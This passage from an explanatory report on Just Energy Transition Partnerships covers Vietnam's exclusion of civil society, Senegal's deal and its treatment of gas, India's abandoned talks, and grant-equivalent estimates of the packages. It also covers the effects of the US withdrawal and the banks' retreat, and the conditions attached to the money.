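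Some donors did object outside the energy talks. The US State Department publicly criticised Khanh's sentence in 2022 and Hong's in 2023, and Vietnam released both women before their full terms ended. Donors may have deliberately kept these protests out of the energy talks, since a government that denies holding political prisoners would probably have refused to discuss them there. The drawback is that Vietnam could ignore what it had agreed about consultation without endangering the partnership.

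EEAS's accounts of the partnership's meetings in July and October 2025 list ministries, state energy companies, embassies, development banks and GFANZ as participants, but no Vietnamese NGO or news outlet. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, attended both meetings and is a member of the secretariat.

International Rivers returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Who pays for a “Just” transition?*, which draws on several years of monitoring of the partnership by the group and the coalition. The study finds a "promising foundation" but "critically insufficient progress" on justice, finance and public participation. International Rivers calculates that the $15.5 billion covers only about 11% of what Vietnam needs, much less than Csanadi and Helmeci's 33%, because the study counts far more of the cost.

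Campaigners wrote the study, and its conclusion about participation is a matter of judgement. International Rivers describes the coalition behind it as more than 30 international and regional groups, including human rights organisations, and the coalition was campaigning over the arrests well before the study came out. But the study's finding on participation is consistent with the lists of who attended the meetings, and its finding on finance is consistent with EVN's own figures. Outside groups can also publish such a study more easily than Vietnamese groups, whose staff would have to consider the risk of prosecution.

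## Senegal's agreement and India's failed negotiations

The G7 named Senegal and India among its candidates in June 2022. Senegal signed a year later, but India never did, and the two sides had dropped the talks by late 2024. Both governments wanted to keep control of their energy policy, but India could much more easily do without the money.

### What Senegal agreed to

At a Paris summit in June 2023, the donors and development banks promised that their €2.5 billion would be "new and additional" finance. In return, Senegal was to raise renewables from about 30% of its installed capacity to 40% by 2030. According to the UK government, it also agreed to publish a long-term strategy for limiting emissions. The United States did not sign the deal, although *The Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) in Senegal* (Gaba, 2023) lists it among the governments that negotiated it.

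The 40% target came partly from Senegalese modelling. *Behind the scenes at Senegal's 'just energy transition partnership'* (Sarr, Waisman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the civil society organisation ENDA Energie compared possible paths to 2050 with help from IDDRI, a French think tank. A 30% target for 2030 would have matched the government's existing plans, which relied on a lot of new gas, while a 40% target was consistent with reaching 75% by 2050. The modellers also checked that the higher target would not hinder supplying electricity to everyone, which was a condition of the deal. In 2019, 30% of households had no electricity.

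Sarr and colleagues, who took part in this work, credit it with creating a sense of ownership in Senegal. About 50 people from government, universities, business and civil society contributed over a year and a half. Simpson and colleagues, however, found that Senegal held no public consultation on the transition until after it had signed. Both accounts can be true, since the dialogue involved invited specialists rather than the wider public.

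President Macky Sall told the summit that renewables would generate 40% of Senegal's electricity, but the target, like Vietnam's relaxed one, covers only capacity. If wind and solar plants produced 20% of their maximum output over a year and gas and oil plants 60%, a system with 40% renewable capacity would get only about 18% of its electricity from renewables. Senegal's share should be higher because the country also uses hydropower.

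### Why donors chose a country with little coal

Senegal's partnership is the only one of the four that does not focus on phasing out coal, according to *Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) with Senegal*, a factsheet from Germany's development ministry (BMZ). Most of Senegal's electricity comes from imported fossil fuels, especially heavy fuel oil, and its power prices are among the highest in Africa, so cheap solar power could lower both emissions and costs.

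Donors were also thinking about what Senegal might build next. Companies had found large oil and gas fields off its coast, and electricity demand was growing fast. In a policy brief, the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung (2026) argues that the partnership was meant to prevent or slow the growth of fossil fuels, because Senegal had little to phase out. The foundation is close to Germany's Left party and critical of the deal, but its explanation fits the deal's terms.

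Diplomacy probably helped too. Sall chaired the African Union in 2022 and was a guest at the summit where the G7 put Senegal on the list. Including Senegal, one of the least developed countries, also let donors answer the complaint that JETPs rewarded only large polluters.

### How the agreement treated gas

According to Energy Voice, the declaration said that Senegal planned to use its gas "as a transitional energy" and that replacing heavy fuel oil with gas would bring a "significant decrease in emissions" compared with the baseline scenario. In return, Senegal accepted that it could not spend JETP money on gas projects. Dialogue Earth's *Can 'just transition partnerships' usher in the end of coal?* describes this as a compromise. The deal did not limit Senegal's gas production or settle how much gas it would export and how much it would burn at home.

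The claim about emissions is true only compared with burning more oil. By late 2026, Senegal's electricity demand was growing by about 12% a year. If switching from oil to gas cut the emissions from each unit of electricity by 30%, this growth would cancel the saving in just over three years, unless renewables met the extra demand.

The two sides described the agreement differently. At the launch, Sall said it would help Senegal secure its energy system "thanks to all our natural resources", which presumably included gas. None of the five donor leaders who gave statements mentioned gas, and several praised the expansion of renewables. Germany could hardly have objected to Senegalese gas, because Chancellor Olaf Scholz had expressed interest in buying it when he visited Dakar in May 2022, while his government was looking for alternatives to Russian supplies.

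The director of ENDA Energie called gas "the elephant in the room" in Climate Home News' *Senegal shows African countries are not passive beneficiaries of climate finance*. He said his organisation had worked to ensure the deal would not hold back Senegal's development. Thomas Scurfield of the Natural Resource Governance Institute, which studies oil, gas and mining policy, told Dialogue Earth it would be very hard to agree a JETP with any gas producer without acknowledging a role for gas.

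This was a real concession to Senegal, but the donors gave up little. They kept their own money out of gas, and Senegal would almost certainly have developed its fields without their approval. A 300-megawatt gas plant at Cap des Biches was already under construction when the parties signed, and the African Export-Import Bank had agreed to help finance another at Saint-Louis. Still, donors cannot fully separate their money from gas, because a government that borrows cheaply for solar power has more of its own money left for other projects.

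Senegal has so far earned less from gas than it hoped. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung reports that the state owns only small stakes in the fields now producing, and that Yakaar-Teranga, a project the government wants to nationalise, has stalled. Prime Minister Ousmane Sonko tried to renegotiate the contracts, but BP refused. The foundation concludes that fossil fuels currently cost the state more than they bring in. That may change as production grows, but gas revenue can't yet pay for the energy transition as the government had planned.

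### A plan two years after the signing

Senegal missed its June 2024 deadline for an investment plan. It had elected a new president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, that March, which probably explains part of the delay. Consultants wrote the plan, submitting drafts between February and May 2025, and the government announced it that July. Csanadi and Helmeci found no plan in October 2025, but they seem to have missed it.

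The new government kept the partnership and its predecessor's gas policy but changed the partnership's domestic goals. The plan, ENERCAP's *Plan d'Investissement de la Transition Energétique du Sénégal* (2025), follows the national development strategy, which calls for cheaper electricity, more jobs, Senegalese-owned energy companies and as little new public debt as possible.

Senegal needs about €9.5 billion by 2030, of which the JETP covers just over a quarter. The government hopes to raise another €3.6 billion from private investors, which would still leave €3.4 billion to find. ENERCAP divides the donors' offer as follows.

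| Type of finance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concessional loans | €1,743 million | 69.7% |
| Equity and direct investment | €302 million | 12.1% |
| Guarantees | €250 million | 10% |
| Grants, including technical assistance | €160 million | 6.4% |
| Loans at market rates | €46 million | 1.8% |

It is less clear who will provide all of this money. ENERCAP attributes 48.5% of the total to donor governments and the European Investment Bank, and 39.4% to multilateral development banks. The remaining 12.1% matches the share listed as equity and direct investment, so about €300 million of the headline sum may have had no named provider two years after the signing.

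The government chose several projects it thought it could start quickly. They include three 100-megawatt solar plants, with batteries that can supply 60 megawatts for three hours, and a programme to bring electricity to villages. Germany's development ministry reported in January 2025 that it was financing two early projects through KfW. Senelec, the national power company, is also installing solar panels and batteries on islands in the Saloum Delta that the main grid can't reach. The electricity will allow fish processors there to refrigerate their catch.

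Senegal does want to close one coal plant, at Sendou. According to ENERCAP, the government first has to work out what closure would cost and then find a grant to pay for it. None of the quick-start projects covers Sendou. Even if the donors agreed to pay, the closure would compete with training, village electricity and other needs for a share of the €160 million in grants.

By the end of September 2025, donors had "effectively mobilised" only 8% of the package, or about €200 million, according to *Transition énergétique au Sénégal* (Wagué, 2026). Lenders had probably paid out less. Wagué still cited this figure in December 2026, after a conference in Dakar on financing the transition, which suggests that nobody had published a newer one. To deliver the rest within five years of signing, donors would have to mobilise money more than nine times as fast as they did in the first 27 months.

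Officials still quote the full original €2.5 billion. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that a director at Senegal's renewable energy agency cited that sum, 1,640 billion CFA francs, in October 2026. allAfrica also reported that a Senegalese delegation spent three days in Johannesburg two months earlier, learning how South Africa turned pledges into investments. South Africa's record is poor, but by then it had at least allocated about two-fifths of its money.

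### Borrowing during a debt crisis

In September 2024, Faye's government announced that its predecessor had concealed the true size of the public debt. Senegal's Court of Auditors largely confirmed this in February 2025, finding that debt at the end of 2023 was almost 100% of GDP, while the previous government had reported about 74%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had approved a programme of about $1.8 billion days after the JETP signing, suspended its payments. In November 2025, an IMF mission left Dakar without agreeing a new programme, and Sonko publicly rejected a restructuring of the debt.

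Later estimates of the debt were higher. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung puts it at about 120% of GDP for 2024. According to Wagué, by December 2026 investors wanted over 14 percentage points more interest from Senegal than from a safe borrower. At that rate, the government could not sensibly borrow on international markets.

The crisis made cheap loans more valuable to Senegal. Solar plants have no fuel costs, so the price of their electricity depends heavily on the interest rate. If a company borrows €100 million for a solar plant and repays it in equal instalments over 20 years, it pays about €6.1 million a year at 2% interest and €11.7 million at 10%. Speakers at the Dakar conference said that a solar plant's power can cost almost twice as much when its finance costs 10% instead of 2%. At the signing, Sall had complained that Senegal built its existing renewables with "unfavourable loans"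 (Legendre and Hood, 2023, *Rich countries pledge $2.7 bn to decarbonise Senegal economy*).

But the crisis also made it riskier for Senegal to borrow, even at low interest rates. The concessional loans in the package equal roughly 5% or 6% of its annual GDP. That is a lot for a government that already struggles to repay its debts, though it would not have caused the crisis. Lenders also have reason to be cautious. Development banks often consider the IMF's view of a country's finances before they lend to its budget, and a suspended IMF programme is a bad sign.

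It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the debt crisis. The government announced the investment plan only two months before the date of the 8% figure, so payments would probably have been low anyway. Wagué also blames a shortage of projects that are ready for finance, as South African officials do. There is no public evidence that a JETP donor cancelled a loan because of the hidden debt. The crisis will probably do more damage from now on, because Senegal has a plan but less room to borrow for it.

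Under ENERCAP, private companies, preferably Senegalese ones, would own two of the three solar plants and borrow for them, which would keep some of the debt off the government's books. But Senelec would still have to buy the plants' electricity for years, and if it could not pay, the government would probably have to step in. Lenders know this and may charge a private plant more because the state behind its main customer is in financial trouble.

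Climate groups in Senegal want debt cancellation instead of more loans, and the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung supports them. They are right that debt relief would give the government more freedom than another cheap loan, but the JETP donors could not provide enough alone, since Senegal also owes money to bondholders and regional banks. Wagué would rather use money already in the region. She points out that West African banks have more cash than they lend, and that Senegal could gradually move some of its electricity subsidies into renewable power.

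### The talks with India

Much less is public about the Indian negotiations. Neither side appears to have published a draft agreement or the amount on offer, so accounts of the talks rely heavily on unnamed sources and outside analysts.

Germany and the United States led the talks with India for the donors. *India-G7 JETP stuck over coal, Centre's insistence on own transition plan* (Jai, 2022) cited unnamed sources who said the talks had stalled by December 2022. The Indian government refused to negotiate over a coal phase-out and wanted to design its own transition plan. It preferred to talk about renewable energy, technology transfer and green jobs.

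In February 2023, Context's *India wants a clean energy transition deal* reported that the money depended on India committing to a date for ending coal use, a condition energy analysts called "unviable". According to the article, India wanted to expand clean energy without promising to phase out coal, and it wanted the money as grants instead of loans. India was asking for far more than the donors had accepted elsewhere, since almost all of their money came as loans, guarantees or investment.

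India's position on coal is better documented than its position on grants. At the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, it publicly insisted that the final text call for a "phasedown" of coal instead of a "phaseout". Santosh Agarwal, a senior official in the coal ministry, later said in a lecture that for India a "transition away from coal is not happening in the near future". *Why India is rebuffing a coal-to-clean deal with rich nations*, from Climate Home News, quotes her and explains the government's view that the world unfairly singles out coal while sparing the oil and gas that rich countries use.

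Senegal's agreement gives that complaint some support. The donors that wanted India to discuss ending coal use accepted gas as a transitional fuel in Senegal. They could reasonably defend this because gas emits less than coal when burned and Senegal's emissions are tiny compared with India's. But an Indian negotiator could fairly ask why the donors accepted Senegal's domestic fuel and not India's.

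The first official confirmation that the talks were over came at the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024. Jochen Flasbarth, state secretary in Germany's development ministry, said in an interview carried in Clean Energy Wire's *India, donor countries give up on Just Energy Transition Partnership* that the governments were no longer pursuing the partnership, "in agreement between India and us". If the press reports are right, India had in practice rejected the central demand about two years earlier, and the donors then accepted that it would not change its position.

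Flasbarth blamed the failure more on "some kind of suspicion over whether the country remains in the driver's seat" than on coal or loans. Donors had repeatedly tried to reassure India about this. He also thought that recipients benefit when donors coordinate, because they don't each bring a different plan, but he admitted that India disagreed. India may have had good reason, because a large country can play donors off against each other more easily when they negotiate separately.

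His account gives only one side, and as a German official he had diplomatic reasons to describe the ending as friendly. The Indian government does not seem to have given its own account. Srestha Banerjee of iFOREST, an Indian think tank, told Clean Energy Wire that the government had been cautious because the partnerships relied so heavily on loans. These explanations are compatible, since India would have had to borrow for a transition it did not want to make at the donors' pace.

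### Why India could refuse

A coal phase-out would also have been much harder in India than in South Africa, which accepted its deal because its plants were old and Eskom was in debt, the energy researcher Sandeep Pai told IndiaSpend in *COP27*. India's coal plants are less than fifteen years old on average, according to Gillispie's *The Struggle for (Cleaner) Power*, so closing them early would raise the same question of costly compensation as in Indonesia.

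Pai also told Dialogue Earth that the proposed packages were "loose change" for a country where the transition could directly affect 13 to 20 million people in coal-related jobs. Even if India had received as much as Indonesia's $20 billion and spent all of it on those workers rather than on new power plants, each would have got only $1,000 to $1,540.

However, while India could reject the donors' terms, it could not put forward a costed alternative to a coal phase-out. CSIS's *The G7 and Indian Just Energy Transition Partnership Roadmap* noted that the government had no national policy on a just transition and no detailed estimate of its cost. Local researchers had given South Africa and Senegal a plan or a target to bring to the talks, but India had nothing similar.

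India also had less need to agree. In May 2022, a month before the G7 named India as a candidate, Germany had promised it at least €10 billion by 2030 under a separate partnership on green development. That was four times Senegal's package, from a single donor, and it did not require India to phase out coal. The G7 governments also wanted closer ties with India and access to its market, so they were unlikely to cut off other support because one negotiation failed. Flasbarth said Germany would instead help India expand renewable energy, which was close to what India had reportedly asked for in 2022.

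Senegal had no comparable alternative. It got the donors to accept gas and to make universal access to electricity a goal, but it received only €160 million in grants, a slightly larger share of its package than in the other three. The donors were evidently more flexible about a recipient's energy policy than about the kind of money they offered. Once the debt crisis began, additional grants would have helped Senegal far more than the wording on gas.

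### No fifth partnership

Senegal's agreement is still the latest JETP. Csanadi and Helmeci report that talks about extending the model to other countries have stopped. In November 2023, Simpson and colleagues predicted that there would be few or no new JETPs until the existing ones had proved successful. They expected governments to turn to "country platforms", in which development banks and ministries prepare a joint investment programme for one sector without a grand announcement by heads of government. Madhura Joshi of the think tank E3G suggested a similar arrangement for India after its JETP talks ended.

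The donors have not formally given up on new partnerships. According to the UK government, South Africa's partners promised in their plans for 2026 to draw lessons for "future JETP countries", but they did not name any.

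## How much money arrived and what it was worth

The four partnerships' headline sums total almost $47 billion. Most of that money has not reached a project, and nobody can say exactly how much has, because governments and donors count it at different stages.

| Country | Headline sum at signing | Public part | Grants as a share of the public part | Latest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $8.5 billion (since raised to about $14 billion) | Almost all | 4% at signing, about 7% by mid-2024 | $5.8 billion "allocated", May 2026 |
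| Indonesia | $20 billion (since raised to $21.4 billion) | $11.4 billion | 2.6% | $3.93 billion "utilised", August 2026 |
| Vietnam | $15.5 billion | $8.08 billion in 2023, about $7 billion after the US withdrawal | 4% | €284–362 million signed, of which €13.71 million paid, late 2026 |
| Senegal | €2.5 billion | Up to €2.5 billion, though about €300 million has no named provider | 6.4% | About €200 million "effectively mobilised", September 2025 |

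The amounts in the last column can't be meaningfully ranked or added up because they measure different things. South Africa counts money once a donor has assigned it to a programme, which can be years before the donor pays it. The Vietnamese figure covers only signed loans for three projects.

Cash paid out would be the fairest basis for comparing the four countries, but no such figure seems to exist for all of them. The money comes through dozens of separate contracts, and each lender keeps its own records. Jain and Bustami tried to compile the payments in early 2025 and arrived at about $1.2 billion each for South Africa and Indonesia. They had no breakdown for Vietnam or Senegal. Their total for Indonesia is doubtful because the rows for individual donors add up to about $7.3 billion and mostly repeat pledges rather than show payments.

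In July 2025 a senior Indonesian official said that donors had disbursed $1.2 billion, according to Carbon Pulse's *Indonesia sees JETP cash, $5-6 bln more in pipeline* (2025). Donors could have paid out that much, because a few policy-based loans can move a lot of money quickly. But the figure is close to the $1.1 billion that Airlangga had described four months earlier as funding commitments, so the official may have meant commitments too.

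The newest Indonesian total, $3.93 billion, may also include money from outside the JETP. In February 2026, ANTARA reported that Indonesia had "utilized" about $3.5 billion from the JETP and the Asia Zero Emission Community together. VietnamPlus' *Indonesia disburses 3.5 billion USD from international funds for green economy projects* described the same sum as "disbursed". If Airlangga was still combining the two schemes in August, only part of the $3.93 billion came from the JETP.

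The human rights group Project88 concluded in *Apocalypse soon?* (2024) that donors had mobilised only a fraction of the money for Vietnam. At that point the donors had not signed any project loans.

### What a cheap loan is worth

In a headline sum, a dollar of loans counts the same as a dollar of grants. To compare them, economists calculate a loan's grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift.

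Suppose a government would have to pay 9% a year to borrow for ten years in the market. A donor lends it $100 million at 4% instead, with interest due every year and the principal due at the end. The government saves $5 million a year in interest. Discounted at the market rate, the first year's saving is worth about $4.6 million today and the tenth year's about $2.1 million. All ten together are worth about $32 million, and the other $68 million is ordinary borrowing.

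If the donor charges 8%, the government saves only $1 million a year, and the gift is worth about $6 million. Each loan would add $100 million to a headline sum, and a donor could call both concessional.

The grant equivalent of any loan repaid in this way is L × (m − r) × (1 − (1 + m)^−n) / m, where L is the amount lent, m is the market rate, r is the rate the donor charges and n is the number of years.

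The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, uses a similar calculation but ignores the interest rate a particular country would pay in the market. Since 2018 it has discounted loans to governments at a fixed rate for each income group. If the gift share of a loan is below a set minimum, none of the loan counts as aid.

| Borrower's income group | Discount rate | Minimum gift share | Official value of the $100 million loan at 4% |
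|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle income | 6% | 10% | About $15 million |
| Lower-middle income | 7% | 15% | About $21 million |
| Least developed and other low-income | 9% | 45% | Nothing, because the gift share is only 32% |

Because South Africa is an upper-middle-income country and Senegal is a least developed country, the same loan would count as $15 million of aid to South Africa but as no aid to Senegal. The high minimum for poorer countries gives donors a reason to offer them easier terms.

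The fixed rates can also be badly out of date. At the premium investors demanded in late 2026, Senegal would pay about 18% if a safe borrower paid 4%, and the 4% loan would be worth about $63 million to it. By this calculation the gift is large, but the market rate is so high because investors doubt that Senegal will repay.

A loan's value to the recipient also differs from its cost to the donor. A rich government that borrows at 3% and lends at 4% makes a small profit if the loan is repaid, even though the borrower has received a benefit worth $32 million. This probably explains much of donors' preference for loans over grants, which cost them the full amount.

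Exchange rates can reduce how much a recipient saves from a concessional loan. Jain and Bustami point out that loans in foreign currency are less attractive to recipients than loans in their own. If the dollar gains 3% a year against the rand, a 4% dollar loan costs South Africa about 7.1% a year in rand.

### The gift in each package

There seems to be no published grant equivalent for any of the packages, and the terms of many loans are not public. The pledges that Jain and Bustami list still allow a rough estimate. The table below adds the grants to the gift in the concessional loans. It gives two totals, the first assuming that every such loan is as generous as the 4% loan above, and the second assuming that every one is like the 8% loan.

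| Country | Total pledges | Grants | Concessional loans | Gift with generous loans | Gift with less generous loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $11.6 billion | $0.76 billion | $6.8 billion | $2.9 billion (25%) | $1.2 billion (10%) |
| Indonesia | $21.6 billion | $0.30 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.6 billion (12%) | $0.7 billion (3%) |
| Vietnam | $15.8 billion | $0.32 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.2 billion (8%) | $0.5 billion (3%) |

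The pledges date from before the US withdrawal and include the private half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese packages. The estimate assigns no gift value to guarantees and commercial loans, which is slightly too low because a guarantee can lower a borrower's interest rate. But South Africa's share may be too high, because its concessional loans include about $2.2 billion from Spain that is mostly export credits.

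Even with generous loans, about three-quarters of the South African package is ordinary finance, and the proportion is higher in the other two packages. Ordinary finance is still useful, because a country that can't borrow enough at any reasonable price gains from access to money as well as from a low rate. But a government that gives up coal in return for a $20 billion package receives a gift of perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion.

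The usual figures also overstate the share of grants in the Asian packages. Csanadi and Helmeci put grants at about 4% of the total in South Africa, 3% in Indonesia and 4% in Vietnam, but the percentages for Indonesia and Vietnam are shares of the public money alone. When the banks' half is included, grants make up about 1.4% of the total in Indonesia and 2% in Vietnam.

### What the grants paid for

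Early figures for South Africa's grants varied widely. ODI's *What’s the state of play on Just Energy Transition Partnerships?* (2022) put them at less than 3% of the offer and also at less than $20 million, which would have been about 0.2%. TIPS's figure of $330 million from the same year is more credible because it comes with a breakdown by donor.

*Just Energy Transition Partnership grants and country platforms* (Selvaraju, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the London School of Economics, analyses how donors distributed the grants in Indonesia and South Africa. It responds to a concern that heavy reliance on loans had put the "just" part of the transition at risk, especially in countries with growing debts. The study is meant to help design country platforms, which the researchers describe as giving recipients more ownership and fitting better with long-term national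 plans.

Some donors have distributed their grants in South Africa much faster than others. By Jain and Bustami's count, Germany had distributed $171 million of the $241 million it pledged, while the Netherlands had distributed only $7 million of $167 million and the Climate Investment Funds $2 million of $50 million. All donors together had distributed $373 million, compared with the $613 million that Engineering News reported as allocated by mid-2024. Both figures draw on the Presidency's register of grants, so the difference is probably largely money that had been allocated but not yet paid.

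Grants are often too small to pay for a closure or a pension scheme. Indonesia's 44 approved grants total $206.6 million, an average of about $4.7 million each. Yustika and Iyer want grants to pay for feasibility studies and environmental checks for risky renewable projects, and for retraining workers. Those are sensible uses, but they would all have to be funded from the same small sum.

Not all grants support workers and coal towns. The Dutch grant for Johannesburg, for example, was for a waste-to-electricity plant, and the German one was for the ADB's coal scheme. Csanadi and Helmeci use the grant share as a rough measure of spending on justice, but they warn that it probably overstates that spending. Some grants pay for foreign advisers and so never enter the recipient's budget.

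ODI raised a reasonable argument for keeping grants to these countries small. Grant money is scarce, and the poorest countries need it to adapt to climate change and recover from disasters, while middle-income countries collect more tax and can borrow. The argument is good against grants for an Indonesian solar farm, which will earn revenue. It is weaker against grants for retraining South African miners, and it hardly applies to Senegal.

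### New money and old money

Aid specialists call money "additional" if the recipient would not have received it otherwise. If the JETP donors would have lent Indonesia the same amount anyway, Indonesia accepted targets for its power sector and got no extra money in return.

The donors promised Senegal "new and additional" finance, but their record elsewhere is mixed. According to Jain and Bustami, donors had allocated some of the money before they announced the partnerships and included it to raise the headline sum. An Indonesian finance expert told Dialogue Earth that people had expected the deal to be cheaper than usual, with "friendlier terms", but that countries were getting "business-as-usual money", the kind they already received from donors and development banks. Hauber reached much the same conclusion after examining the packages.

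Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the money is new. To find one, a researcher would have to estimate what each donor would have lent without the partnership, perhaps from its lending in earlier years, and check whether the donor cut its other aid to the same country. Donors don't publish such estimates and have little reason to.

Individual cases don't settle whether JETP money was new. The Jakarta metro lines and Vietnam's Binh Duong substation were both planned before they received JETP loans, but lenders can still put new money into a project that was already planned.

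The total can also change depending on which loans are counted, even if the country receives the same amount of money. In November 2026, the ADB approved a $500 million loan for energy reforms in Indonesia. Xinhua's report on the loan does not mention the JETP, but if Indonesia decides to count the loan, its total will rise by about 13%.

Increases in pledges deserve the same caution. Between late 2023 and early 2025, Germany raised its South African pledge by about half, to $1.8 billion, and the World Bank and the African Development Bank raised theirs, so South Africa's total grew even though the United States had left. The increases are a good sign of commitment, but they don't show how much of the added money South Africa would have received anyway under another name.

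Relabelling existing aid still has some value. A partnership can steer that aid towards the power grid, and a government can plan better if it knows what every donor is offering. But these benefits come from coordination, and the donors could have coordinated without announcing a headline total.

### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump rescinded the plan that guided American climate finance abroad. Accounts differ on when the United States formally left the partnerships. The UK government says the United States withdrew from the South African partnership on 28 February, while Csanadi and Helmeci say it ended its commitments to all three countries on 5 March.

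The later date is probably when the news became public. The Jakarta Post's *United States withdrawing from JETP, sources say* (6 March 2025) reported that the head of South Africa's project unit, Joanne Yawitch, had confirmed the withdrawal on 5 March. Energy Connects' *Japan, Germany Step Up on Indonesia Climate Deal as US Exits* reported that Japan's finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, had confirmed that the United States had given up its leading role in Indonesia.

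The United States cancelled a potential $1 billion of commercial investment in South Africa and the unallocated part of a $56 million grant pledge. Jain and Bustami count $32 million in American grants already distributed there, so the cancelled grants were probably worth less than $30 million.

The losses were larger in Indonesia, where the United States had pledged about $2.07 billion: $1 billion in guarantees, $1 billion in commercial loans and $67 million in grants. It had pledged Vietnam about $1.05 billion, including $50 million in grants. Most of the money pledged to the two countries was lost because the United States had paid out only a fraction of it before leaving.

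None of the American money was in concessional loans. Csanadi and Helmeci calculate that the United States accounted for only about 10% of the donors' pledges, and describe its contribution as "not particularly high quality". The gift estimates above support this view. American grants to the three countries came to $180 million, or 3% to 8% of the total gift, depending on how generous the other donors' loans are. These percentages leave out the value of the $1 billion guarantee for Indonesia, which would have let the World Bank lend more.

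The other donors have since pledged enough to replace much of what was lost. According to S&P Global, Airlangga said in March 2025 that Indonesia would still receive its $20 billion. By September, Indonesia's partners had raised the pledge to $21.4 billion. Vietnam's partners proposed replacing less than half of what it had lost.

Besides withdrawing from the partnerships, the Trump administration proposed cutting a $275 million contribution to the Climate Investment Funds and another environmental fund. The Climate Investment Funds support coal closures in South Africa and Indonesia. Norly Mercado of the campaign group 350.org warned that the American exit set "a dangerous precedent". No other donor appears to have followed so far, and the remaining donors in South Africa's group have publicly reaffirmed their commitment.

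### The banks' retreat

Csanadi and Helmeci think the collapse of GFANZ, which was to raise the private half of both Asian packages, was the bigger blow. As Republican politicians attacked climate-minded investing, several large financial institutions left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, the part of GFANZ that set climate standards for lending. Csanadi and Helmeci attribute the departures to fear of reprisals, including from the US Justice Department.

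Bank of America, HSBC and MUFG, which had all joined GFANZ's working group for Indonesia, left the banking alliance between December 2024 and July 2025. In October 2025, its remaining members voted to stop operating as an alliance. Banks can still lend to an Indonesian wind farm, and Yustika and Iyer report that GFANZ members reaffirmed their commitment to Indonesia in 2025. But a bank that has left a climate alliance for political reasons is under less pressure to make a difficult loan on climate grounds.

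Csanadi and Helmeci are clearly right about volume. The banks' share of the two Asian packages was $17.75 billion, more than four times the total US pledge to all three countries. The comparison looks different if we count only the gift element of the money, because the banks were offering loans at market rates, so Indonesia and Vietnam would lose access to capital rather than aid.

It is also unclear how much of the private money would have arrived without the political backlash. The banks had made only a loose promise, and PLN's slowness to sign contracts and EVN's late payments were already hindering lending before 2025. The $17.75 billion was already unlikely to arrive, and the retreat probably made it very unlikely.

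The two shocks also had a common political cause, a change of government in one country. Csanadi and Helmeci expect the United States and many private lenders to stay away until at least 2029, by which time the original deadlines for all four partnerships will have passed.

### How much of the need the money covers

Estimates of how much of a country's needs a JETP covers differ widely, mainly because they divide by different totals.

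| Country | Money counted | Need it is compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Full package, $15.5 billion | Aid and foreign investment for energy, $46.1 billion | 34% |
| Vietnam | Full package, $15.5 billion | National power plan to 2030, $134.7 billion | 12% |
| Vietnam | Public money after the US withdrawal, about $7 billion | National power plan to 2030, $134.7 billion | 5% |
| Indonesia | Original package, $20 billion | Investment plan to 2030, $97.1 billion | 21% |
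| Indonesia | Public money, $11.4 billion | Investment plan to 2030, $97.1 billion | 12% |
| Indonesia | Original package, $20 billion | Investment plan to 2050, $580.3 billion | 3% |
| South Africa | Pledges in early 2025, $12.8 billion | Implementation Plan, $98.3 billion | 13% |
| South Africa | Money allocated by May 2026, $5.8 billion | Implementation Plan, $98.3 billion | 6% |

International Rivers' figure of about 11% for Vietnam is close to the share of the national power plan that the full package covers. Csanadi and Helmeci's 33% comes from the narrower estimate. The 33% figure is useful for judging the donors' offer, because nobody expected them to pay for the whole power system. But it rests on the assumption that Vietnam can find almost $90 billion at home, so readers could easily misread it to mean that a third of the transition is funded.

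The share of South Africa's estimated need that the $12.8 billion covers depends on what the government included in its plan. About $21 billion of the need is for green hydrogen and $8.5 billion is for electric vehicles. Both may be good investments, but leaving them out would raise the share from 13% to almost 19%.

None of the partnerships was supposed to cover the full cost. Defenders of the headline sums usually describe them as a first payment to attract other investors. Jain and Bustami accept that this is possible but see no clear plans for raising the rest. They put the total need in South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam at $330 billion, so even if the donors and banks paid everything they promised, the three countries would still have to find more than $280 billion.

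Csanadi and Helmeci suggest, as one option, that the partnerships fund only coal plant closures and support for the workers affected, mostly through grants or very cheap loans, and leave hydrogen and new industries to other sources. The recipients would keep full control over the rest of their energy policy but lose a route to larger sums.

South Africa's plan puts the cost of closing coal plants at $4.3 billion, half of its original package. Indonesia's plan allows $2.4 billion for the same purpose, about a fifth of the $11.4 billion in public money it was promised. Both estimates are below what donors have promised, mostly as loans, but they may be far too low. At the price PLN put on Cirebon-1, all $11.4 billion would buy out only three Indonesian plants.

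## Conditions and control over decisions

The grant portion of each package was small, and recipients had to meet conditions to get even that. The conditions range in scope from a whole country's emissions to a single power line. Donors have let recipients change the broadest conditions, but individual lenders have kept tight control over what their own loans pay for.

### Five kinds of condition

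National emissions targets are the broadest condition. Vietnam accepted an emissions ceiling of 170 million tonnes for its power sector in December 2022, before it knew what type of finance it would get. *Just Energy Transition Partnerships: An inclusive climate finance approach?* (Karg, Gupta and Chen, 2025) reports that the donors first broke down their offer by type of finance in March 2023 and revised the breakdown three times by October. South Africa also signed before it knew the type of finance, and its Presidency expected mostly grants.

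These targets have proved easy to change. Indonesia took the smelters' coal plants out of its target, and Vietnam redefined its target for renewables. No donor is publicly known to have withdrawn money in response.

A second kind of condition requires a government to carry out reforms before it receives a policy-based loan. For example, South Africa had to license a separate grid company before the World Bank would pay out a $1 billion loan in 2023.

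Lenders can also earmark a loan for a named project. France's €67 million loan to Vietnam's grid company is for a 500-kilovolt transmission line through Ho Chi Minh City and Dong Nai province, so the company can't spend it on another line, even one it needs more. Earmarking makes it easy to check where the money went, but it gives the lender a large say in what gets built.

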